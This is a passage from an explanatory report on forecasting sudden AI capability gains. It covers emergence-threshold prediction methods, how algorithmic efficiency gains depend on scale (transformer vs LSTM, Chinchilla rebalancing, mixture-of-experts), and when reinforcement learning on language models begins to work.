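|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813–2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9× | 11 |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825–1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3× | 11 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9× | 5 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712–1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3× | 7 |

All four predictions fall within 0.1 nats of the true values, which was the team's standard for success. That standard is looser than it sounds, because 0.1 nats is the gap between the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models in Meta's Llama 2 family, which were trained on the same amount of text. An error of that size would correspond to a factor of about 2.6 in compute, or seven to eight months. Most of the actual errors were well below the limit.

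The uncertainty ranges did worse. The 90% intervals contain the true value for GSM8K and CommonsenseQA but miss it for MMLU and CoLA. The single best estimate for GSM8K lies just outside its own interval because the two are calculated separately. Four cases are too few to judge calibration, but the intervals look too narrow. On CoLA the ability appeared at a higher loss than predicted, so a forecaster relying on the method would have received the warning late.

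The method also fails abruptly when the available models are too weak. For CommonsenseQA, removing only the most advanced checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. For MMLU, removing two checkpoints left an error of 0.076, and removing a third raised it to 0.664. The intervals were also far from the true value in both cases, so a forecaster who doesn't yet know that value can't tell from the fit alone whether the models are close enough to the threshold.

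The method gives at most about a fourfold lead in compute. If compute grows 4.6-fold a year, that lead lasts ln 4 / ln 4.6 = 0.91 years, or eleven months. Growth rates between fourfold and sixfold a year give a range of nine to twelve months. These estimates are optimistic because better methods also increase the ability gained from a given amount of compute. By the capability-index equation in the last section, a fourfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23 units of ability. The best models gained that much in about five months from compute and better methods together.

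Snell and colleagues contrast their result with that of OpenAI, which reported predicting some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI's problem was much easier because its small models had already started to improve on the tasks in question.

The team also made a real forecast, for a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of them. The fit placed the take-off point at a loss about 0.15 nats below the largest model's. Under the Llama 2 scaling law, a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Trained on the same amount of text, it would need 4.6 times the compute of the 70-billion model, or one year of growth in training compute. Another method of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider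 interval of 225 to 830 billion. Meta didn't release a larger Llama 2, so nobody can check the forecast.

Outsiders can use the method only on models whose weights they can fine-tune, and only for tasks with many examples. The smallest useful training samples often contained a few hundred examples. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues trained on its test questions and tested on a separate validation set. FrontierMath's core set had only 300 problems, most of them private, which leaves little to train on.

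### Counting rare successes

A forecaster can also check whether a model that scores zero would occasionally succeed if given more attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model attempt each problem until it succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 times. The number of successes divided by the number of attempts estimates the success rate. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would almost certainly look like zero in an ordinary test.

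If loss falls as a power of model size N, and the model must get every token right, the success rate P should follow

P = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are constants. Taking logarithms twice gives log(−log P) = log c − α × log N, a straight line that a forecaster can extend.

Hu and colleagues used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion. Their best prediction was 5.987% on the programming test HumanEval, where the model scored 5.990%. With a second set of training text, the prediction was about 3% too high in relative terms, and on a task of guessing films from emojis it was 19% too high. Because the team trained each model on text in proportion to its size, going from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters took only about 2.6 times the compute, less than the best leads that Snell and colleagues achieved.

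*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) suggests that the approach can work across larger gaps in compute. It fitted curves to the GSM8K pass rates of Pythia, a family of small open models, and tried to predict the pass rate of the largest one. The fitted constants stabilized once the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the largest model's compute. A hundredfold gap would give about three years' warning at recent growth rates. However, all the models came from one family trained on the same text, and the largest used only about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

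The straight line also doesn't fit some tasks. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rose faster with model size than a straight line would, and on the other three the smallest models never succeeded. They showed mathematically that success on tasks with many steps should instead rise more slowly than the line, because the hardest step eventually limits the score.

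Hu and colleagues favor the explanation that a model contains several internal mechanisms for the same task, and one that improves faster with size eventually takes over. If so, small models succeed mostly through the slower-improving mechanism, and their successes reveal little about the faster one. Forecasts based on small models would then predict the capability too late on the tasks that jump most. Hu and colleagues fitted this explanation to the data after the fact and describe their test of it as superficial.

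Repeated sampling doesn't work for multiple-choice tests because guessing already succeeds a quarter of the time. Fine-tuning still works for these tests, which made up two of the team's four tasks.

### Using a loss threshold from another model

If someone has already found the loss at which an ability appears, a developer can calculate when its own models will get there. Du and colleagues write the scaling law for a fixed amount of text as L(N) = L∞ + (N0/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no model can avoid and N0 and α are constants. A model reaches a threshold η when its size is

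N = N0 × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Snell and colleagues made the same kind of conversion to turn their APPS prediction into a parameter count.

A threshold found on one family of models doesn't transfer easily to another, because pretraining loss depends on the text and how the developer tokenizes it. MMLU scores began to rise at about 2.2 nats in the models from Du and colleagues and at 1.81 in OpenLLaMA. Measuring every model's loss on the same text only partly solves this. Snell and colleagues did so for two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed in their training text and tokenizer, and MMLU scores began to rise at 2.23 nats in the first and 2.32 in the second. That gap is almost as large as the maximum error the team was willing to accept, though they correctly predicted from their fits that scores would rise first in the second version.

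### Later tests of downstream prediction

All these methods assume that task performance follows pretraining loss or model size in a regular way. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, went up and down, or rose suddenly.

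Small changes in the setup also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten tasks and found different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores rose and fell as loss improved, while the other's followed a clean curve. One difference between the setups was the number of answer choices. This raises a concern about emergence laws, because Snell and colleagues validated theirs on four tasks, including CommonsenseQA.

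The 39% figure comes from one study's models and may not apply generally. Some of the apparent failures also had simple causes. For example, BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's data because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend appeared in the other group's data, which covered a wider range.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It trains a neural network on the histories of open models to predict later accuracy from earlier accuracy and detailed loss data. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. But the accuracy history contains little information while a model is still at chance, and the average error could be low even if the network missed the few tasks where accuracy rises suddenly. The result is better evidence that the method can extend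 a curve that has begun to rise than that it can predict when a flat curve will start rising.

Chance may account for part of the difficulty. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the same ability appeared abruptly at different points in training, depending on the model's random starting values. Larger models acquired abilities earlier and more often. Copying the relevant attention patterns (which determine what parts of the text the model draws on) from a later checkpoint into an earlier one made the ability appear early. These results suggest that a threshold is better described as a range of scales over which success becomes likely, and a developer that trains one very large model sees only one of the possible outcomes.

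A developer could instead watch for signs inside the model during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random starting values. Each eventually learned to continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what followed the first time. Before that, each model formed a simpler component that attends to the previous token. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they gained the full ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), about 15% of the training run in advance.

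That is much less notice than fine-tuning gives, and only the developer can see the signal. The researcher must also know in advance which component to look for. Howe built an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful for other reasons, and the component set off false alarms in all ten models that could never learn the full ability. Requiring early signs of the ability in the model's behavior as well prevented these false alarms.

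### When the training recipe changes

An emergence law predicts a threshold for base models built with one training recipe. It can't predict when someone will find a better recipe, which can move the threshold a long way. Du and colleagues point to Llama-13B, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, thanks to more training text and better filtering. The threshold for instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a model on tasks phrased as instructions, also moved. Wei and colleagues cite one study in which instruction tuning helped only at about 10^23 FLOP, and another, published shortly afterward, in which it worked on smaller models of a different design.

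Monitoring during training has the same weakness. In a separate set of small image-recognition models, the monitor of Howe's that best avoided false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps. That warning collapsed when Howe changed how the models were trained, because the monitor relied on features of the original training method.

The APPS forecast, for example, applies only to a Llama 2 base model that sees two worked examples and gives one answer. It does not cover a 70-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning, or one that can run its code and try again. Either could solve APPS problems well before a 325-billion-parameter base model existed, without making the forecast wrong.

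The fine-tuning runs give some evidence about what new kinds of post-training might do. On CoLA, fine-tuning on all the data lowered the take-off point so far that even the weakest checkpoint had passed it. If modest extra training can bring out an ability in such weak models, a better post-training method might do so too, so a forecaster should treat the predicted threshold for the base model as an upper limit on the scale required. Failure after fine-tuning is less informative. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a single task may do little for agents, which have to combine many skills, so a model that still fails after fine-tuning could succeed with a different kind of training.

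## Methods whose advantage grows with compute

When developers change their training recipe, forecasters need to know how much better the new recipe will work on models far larger than those used to test it. Small experiments can show this only if the advantage stays the same as models grow, or changes in a way that forecasters can extrapolate.

The usual measure is compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If a model trained the new way with 10^21 FLOP reaches the same loss as one trained the old way with 3 × 10^21, the gain is 3. At its recent growth rate, training compute triples in about nine months. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading companies frequently find gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10.

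A scale-independent method has the same gain at every amount of compute, so one small-scale test is enough to measure it, while a scale-dependent method's gain changes with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a method with a gain of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25. Gains can also shrink as compute grows. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that work at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

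### Where two loss curves cross

Suppose that the reducible loss (the part above the floor that no model can get below) is A × C^(−α) with the old method and B × C^(−β) with the new one, where C is training compute. If B is larger than A and β is larger than α, the new method is worse in small runs and better in large ones. The curves cross where the two losses are equal:

A × C^(−α) = B × C^(−β)

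C^(β − α) = B / A

C* = (B / A)^(1/(β − α))

C*, the method's viability threshold, depends heavily on the difference between the exponents. If B/A is 1.5, the curves cross at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP when the exponents differ by 0.010, but at about 5 × 10^14 FLOP when they differ by 0.012. An error of 0.002 in one exponent therefore moves the threshold almost a thousandfold, equivalent to more than four years of compute growth.

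Much of that sensitivity comes from holding A and B fixed. They are the losses at a single FLOP, where nobody has measured anything. An experimenter knows the ratio of the two losses, r, at some compute C0 within the tested range, and can write the threshold as

C* = C0 × r^(1/(β − α))

In the first case above, the new method's loss is about 3.8% higher at 10^16 FLOP. If the experimenter has measured that ratio accurately, exponent gaps of 0.010 and 0.012 give thresholds of 4 × 10^17 and 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which are close enough for most purposes. But small differences in the gap matter more when the threshold is far away. If the new method's loss is 20% higher at 10^16 FLOP, the same two gaps give thresholds of 8 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^22 FLOP, a difference of about two years. With a gap of 0.010, each 1% error in the ratio r also moves the threshold by a factor of about 2.7.

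The same equations give the compute-equivalent gain of a run that uses the new method with compute C:

gain = (C / C*)^((β − α)/α)

At the threshold the gain is 1, so a developer who switches methods there gets no jump. If α is 0.10 and the gap is 0.010, the gain above the threshold rises by only 26% for each tenfold increase in compute. Such a pretraining method therefore produces a jump only if its advantage grows steeply, or if developers adopt it long after compute passes the threshold.

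### The transformer against the LSTM

The clearest measurements of a gain that depends on scale compare the transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. They come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which used experiments to look for the sources of a much larger gain. An earlier statistical study of hundreds of language models had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given loss about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

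The researchers began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time. Most replacements made a difference of less than a factor of 2. One of the largest gains, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network normalizes its internal signals, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. Multiplying the separate gains from four upgrades to an early transformer design predicted a combined gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. A forecaster who multiplies published gains will therefore expect too large an improvement.

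These upgrades were also no more useful at larger scales. The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters on web text, and the loss curves with and without the upgrades were nearly parallel.

The LSTM's curve was flatter than the transformer's. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at the loss that a small transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 at a lower loss. The first version of the paper reported a similar gain, which Forethought places at about 10^17 FLOP and Epoch AI at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77, equal to nearly three years of compute growth.

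Other estimates for 2017 are somewhat lower. The statistical study attributed a gain of 60 to the transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated 20 to 50 from the translation results in the paper that introduced the transformer. The extrapolation seems reasonable over that distance, though the translation results compare the transformer with different networks on a different task.

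The transformer's advantage over the LSTM on text was already visible in tiny models, and more compute mainly enlarged it, with no obvious threshold. The advantage grew almost fourfold between the two measured points. Extending that trend backward puts the crossover at roughly 10^13 FLOP or less, far too little to train a useful language model. The crossover may depend on the task, since Sanderson and colleagues cite research on speech in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales.

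### Rebalancing model size and text

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes the other large scale-dependent gain to a change in how developers divide their compute. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this.

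The gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule is calculated rather than measured, by assuming that rule is correct and working out how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes. Forethought notes that the two rules are about equally good near 10^20 FLOP and that the gap between them grows above that. At 2023 compute levels, the gain is a factor of 3.7, or about ten months of compute growth. Any developer still using the Kaplan rule could have made this gain in a single training run, but nobody knows how many developers were.

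### Progress with and without more compute

The total differs between versions of the paper. The preprint gives 21,400 for 2017 to 2025 and 6,930 for 2012 to 2023. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, also gives 6,930. The revised paper reduces the total for 2012 to 2023 to 3,360. The table shows where the reduction comes from.

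| Compute-equivalent gain | Preprint | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM, higher loss (about 10^15 FLOP) | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Transformer over LSTM, lower loss | 26 | 29 |
| Transformer over LSTM, extrapolated to 2017 | 91 | 77 |
| Kaplan-style transformer over LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 | 725 | 352 |
| Kaplan-to-Chinchilla rebalancing, 2023 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| All methods, 2012–2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |

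The revised gains are slightly higher where the researchers have data, but half as large at 2023 levels of compute, about five orders of magnitude beyond that data. Like the crossover formula, the forecast is sensitive to the exponents, so a small change in the slopes halves it while barely affecting the fit to existing runs.

The versions differ less on what caused the gains. In each, the transformer and the rebalancing account for about 90% of the total on a log scale. The gains from both depend on compute, so the total is far smaller if compute stays fixed. In the revised version, the total gain is only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. Forethought also compares growing and fixed compute, using the preprint's figures for 2017 to 2025. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13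 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the transformer.

The rate of progress also depends on the method used for comparison. One example in the preprint is a series of ever-larger transformers that all share one design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all compared with a simpler transformer. The 63% figure comes from applying one old idea with more and more compute, so it gives no reason to expect a jump.

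These totals are uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the preprint's LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP. The researchers fitted their curves only to results above 10^16, so the data behind the LSTM curve span about one order of magnitude of compute. They may also have undertuned the LSTM. Turning off dropout, a standard setting, improved a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and the researchers acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope.

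Better training data is a rival explanation for much of the measured progress. Epoch AI notes that training a small model on a larger one's outputs can sharply reduce the compute it needs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did not include experiments on training data. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

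The transformer's advantage probably grew with compute, since the curves diverge within the range the team tested. The size of the advantage at today's scales is much less certain.

### Sorting methods by how they scale

Knowing in advance which methods will gain from scale would help forecasters. Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort seven well-known advances by whether their benefit depends on compute. They called an advance compute-independent if it improved on its predecessor by a similar amount at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helped little or did harm at low compute but helped a great deal at high compute.

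They based most of these judgments on published results and on reasoning about how each method works. They classed the transformer, mixture-of-experts models, sparse attention (in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones) and multi-query attention as dependent. They classed layer normalization, rotary position embeddings (a way of encoding word order) and FlashAttention (a faster way of running the same attention calculation on a graphics chip) as independent.

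They then tested all of these except the transformer and mixture-of-experts. They trained small versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps each variant took to match the ordinary model's final loss. Josephson, a member of the team, describes a test model with 165 million parameters, but the current version of the paper reports two models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

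| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The paper's best-known result, a combined gain of 3.5, comes from the smaller model. In the larger model, the combined gain was about half as big. The team takes the 3.5 figure as evidence that AI could keep improving even if compute stopped growing, but the lower gain in the larger model is hard to reconcile with calling these methods compute-independent.

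The evidence for the other group is weaker. Multi-query attention and sparse attention hurt the smaller model and were roughly neutral in the larger one, so neither showed a benefit at either size. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the ordinary model (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition, but the reported gain is 0.96. The two model sizes also differ by only a factor of about two, which is too little to establish a trend.

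Multi-query attention reduces the memory a transformer needs to generate text. A standard transformer keeps a record of every earlier token for each of its attention heads, the parts that draw information from earlier text. With multi-query attention, the heads share one record. In the original 2019 experiments, this barely changed training speed but cut the time needed to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Josephson argues that researchers overlooked the method at first because memory wasn't a major problem for small models, and that it became important as models grew.

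That account of its adoption is reasonable, but the method is a poor example of a benefit nobody could have foreseen. Researchers could have calculated in 2019 how much memory it would save in a much larger model, because the size of the record follows from simple arithmetic. Training loss is also the wrong test for a method meant to make models cheaper to run.

Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that they left out improvements in data, reinforcement learning and techniques that developers apply when running a model. They also acknowledge that their models were small and not fully trained, and that they tested only one combination of methods. Josephson adds that the classification relied more on the literature than on tests at several scales.

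### The disputed case of mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* took a constant twofold gain from earlier studies, because mixture-of-experts is hard to test in tiny models.

Forethought argues that this gain is too small and should grow with compute. It cites one paper that estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10^20 FLOP. In both papers, the advantage over an ordinary transformer grows with compute. But the larger estimate is for the smaller amount of compute, so the papers can't both be right about how the gain changes with compute.

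Sanderson and colleagues also put the gain at a factor of 7 to 11. The upper figure compares DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model trained in 2.8 million chip-hours, with Llama 3.1-405B, an ordinary transformer trained in 30.8 million. The team acknowledges that the models differ in many other ways, including their chips, so this comparison is weak evidence about mixture-of-experts in particular. The lower figure deserves more weight because it comes from a comparison that held compute per token constant.

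If the gain at 2023 compute was 7 rather than the assumed 2, the revised total would rise from 3,360 to about 12,000. This again assumes that gains multiply, which the component tests give reason to doubt. Still, a total can depend heavily on one method whose curve nobody has measured well.

### Does more compute produce new methods?

Scale-dependent gains show that compute makes some existing methods more valuable. A forecaster also needs to know whether compute helps researchers discover methods sooner, because that affects which inputs to track.

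Forethought argues that methods whose advantage grows with compute become easier to discover as compute increases, because a larger gain is easier to notice. A new method usually has to beat an old one that researchers have spent years tuning. A poor choice of settings can hide a small advantage at low compute, but at high compute the advantage may be too large to miss. Forethought suggests that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would still beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one.

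On this view, a forecaster should look at how much compute researchers can spend on a single experiment, because methods should tend to appear soon after their gains become obvious at that scale. The argument also implies that the gain from an overlooked method keeps growing with compute, so a method that would give a gain of 3 today might give a gain of 100 by the time someone finds it. Late discoveries would be rare but would cause the largest jumps.

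The writer Gwern Branwen argues instead that new methods come from trial and error, which requires compute. Many ideas exist for years before anyone can show that they work. Gwern gives the example of shortcut connections, which made very deep image-recognition networks practical and had precursors in 1989. A forecaster therefore can't use a comparison of old and new algorithms to predict what would happen if compute stopped growing, because the newer algorithm might never have been found without that growth. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself on existing hardware.

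If Gwern is right, a forecaster should track a company's total research compute, not just its largest training run. More experiments would mean more discoveries of every kind, including scale-independent ones. Tracking research compute could help predict how often jumps happen, but it would be of little use for predicting when the next one will come or which benchmark it will affect.

According to Josephson, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that large experiments are essential because researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller ones. Davidson also notes that progress hasn't slowed even though very few organizations can now afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that experiments now considered small would have been enormous a few years ago. An experiment on hundreds of modern chips is small compared with the training of GPT-4, but it may be large enough to reveal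 a gain that depends on scale.

The history of the transformer mostly supports Davidson. By Barnett's count, the experiments behind it took very little compute by today's standards, and in the later comparison with LSTMs, the steeper curve appeared in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. But the transformer was an easy case because it was already ahead at the smallest scale. If a method started out worse, researchers would have to notice that its disadvantage was shrinking and trust the trend enough to pay for a larger test.

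The Kaplan rule shows that such extrapolations can go wrong. Kaplan and colleagues measured how loss changed with scale but still recommended the wrong balance between model size and amount of training text. Later researchers traced the error to using small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and fixing the length of the warm-up period at the start of training. As Davidson argues, more careful work might have avoided some of these mistakes, but the developers who followed the rule had no easy way to know about them.

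If careful extrapolation works, the leading companies may know about a coming jump well before it happens. They could find a method in small runs, estimate how much compute it needs before it starts to help, and wait until their next large model to use it. Outsiders could make the same estimate only for published methods, and the compute of the largest models would be a poor guide to when the method was discovered.

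These views are largely compatible. Researchers can discover a method with little compute and still need a large run to convince anyone to adopt it. Adoption matters more than discovery to a forecaster, but none of these studies measures how long adoption takes.

### From lower loss to higher scores

Almost all the gains in this section refer to pretraining loss, but forecasters want to predict benchmark scores. The earlier trend, in which GPQA Diamond scores rise by 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, gives a rough conversion. A tenfold gain would add about 12 points, and the 3.7-fold gain from rebalancing would add about 7. This assumes that a lower loss has the same effect on scores whether it comes from a better method or from more compute, which is plausible for changes like rebalancing but much less certain for those that alter the training text.

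The effect could be much larger on a benchmark where scores are about to rise sharply. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues gave at most about a fourfold lead in compute, and a switch with a gain of 3.7 would use up most or all of that lead in one release.

Some useful methods don't lower the loss. In the larger of the two test models, FlashAttention had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.00, but it cut training time from 484 to 320 minutes. Multi-query attention reduces the hardware time a model needs to write long answers. Either method can raise scores on hard problems because a developer can train the model for longer, or let it work for longer, on the same budget. A forecaster who tracks only loss would miss this effect.

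The same is true of post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate, this time measured from scores, that early reasoning models had a gain of roughly 10 on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH. This is close to the GPQA trend, on which a model would have needed 15 times as much compute to match o1-preview. Nobody has published a curve showing how this gain changes with base model size, although Forethought suspects it grows.

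## When reinforcement learning on language models starts to work

The reasoning models of 2024 are the best-documented case of a known technique, reinforcement learning, becoming usable. OpenAI kept its training method for o1 and o3 private, but in January 2025 DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Outside researchers could then test what a base model must have for the technique to work.

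### How the training loop works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's simplest version of this method, R1-Zero, started from the DeepSeek-V3 base model. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. A program compared the final answers with the correct ones or ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek rewarded correct solutions but gave the model no examples of how to reason.

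The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9 and that of each failure is about −0.26, so the update strongly favors the one solution that worked. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the question's rewards, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. It also learns nothing from the rewards on a question it always gets right.

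DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution. During training, the model's solutions grew longer and began to include checks of earlier work and alternative approaches.

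### How often the base model must succeed

The earlier formula for all-or-nothing scoring also applies to the steps of a solution. If a solution has T steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, its success rate is s = p^T. *E3-TIR* (2026) uses this formula to explain why models struggle to learn long tasks from scratch. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^K, as in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026). The table applies both formulas to a 20-step solution.

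| Reliability per step | Success rate | Problems with a success in 16 attempts | Attempts needed for an 87% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 1.3% | about 2,600 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 17% | about 180 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 87% | 16 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 99.9% | 5 |

A modest gain in the base model can make reinforcement learning start to work. Raising per-step reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the share of problems with at least one success from 17% to 87%, so about 28 questions in a batch of 32 would be useful for training instead of 5.

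The switch takes more calendar time than the table might suggest. By the capability-index equation, a rise from 1.2% to 12% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.3 requires a gain of about 8 index points, or a year of progress at the pace before April 2024. With a slope of 0.15, the same rise takes two years.

A developer can also sample more attempts. With about 180 per problem, the model with a reliability of 0.8 would find successes as often as the better model does with 16, but its updates would still be noisier. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that the signal-to-noise ratio of a single attempt can't exceed the square root of the success rate, a limit of 0.11 at a 1.2% success rate and 0.35 at 12%.

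The least realistic assumption in the formula p^T is that any single mistake makes the whole solution fail. A model that gets 80% of its steps right, but notices and fixes half of its mistakes, has an effective reliability of 90% per step. Learning to self-correct during training, as R1-Zero did, could therefore raise a model above the threshold. Once a few self-corrected solutions earn rewards, the model corrects itself more often and begins to solve problems that it used to fail.

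### What happens when every attempt fails

Experiments confirm that training stalls without early successes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular quotation. Models that had already learned the quotation soon produced it reliably, but a model that had not learned it never produced it and so never earned a reward. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that generate video. Rewarding only complete success worked on mazes, which the starting model could often solve, but gave little useful signal on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which the model almost never solved.

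Several changes to training get around this barrier without a better base model. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested methods that reward partial progress, encourage varied attempts or assign credit to individual steps. None of them helped on a graph-search task that the base model never solved. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set did help, without any change to the algorithm.

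*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on programming problems that it had never fully solved. Giving partial credit for the share of test cases passed got learning started, but the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps. A developer who tracked only fully correct programs could easily have stopped training too soon.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. They measured pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

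The threshold therefore depends on the training problems and the recipe as well as the base model. A forecaster who calculates it for the hardest problems alone will predict that reinforcement learning starts to work later than it actually does.

### Does it take a large base model?

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves instead of reasoning better. The method worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek concluded that its success depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

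DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning on a smaller model with distillation, in which the smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. It fine-tuned several open models on 800,000 examples produced with R1 but did not train them with reinforcement learning. The table compares these distilled models with others trained by reinforcement learning from a base model, including replications listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

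| Model | Parameters | Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Distillation | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | Distillation | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | Distillation | 72.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 22.3% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 43.3% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.4% |
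| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| R1-Zero | 671 billion (37 billion per token) | Reinforcement learning | 77.9% |

The same 32-billion-parameter base model scored 26 points higher after distillation than after reinforcement learning, and even a distilled 7-billion-parameter model outscored the 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. Small models can evidently hold much of the ability, but it is hard to produce in them through reinforcement learning alone.

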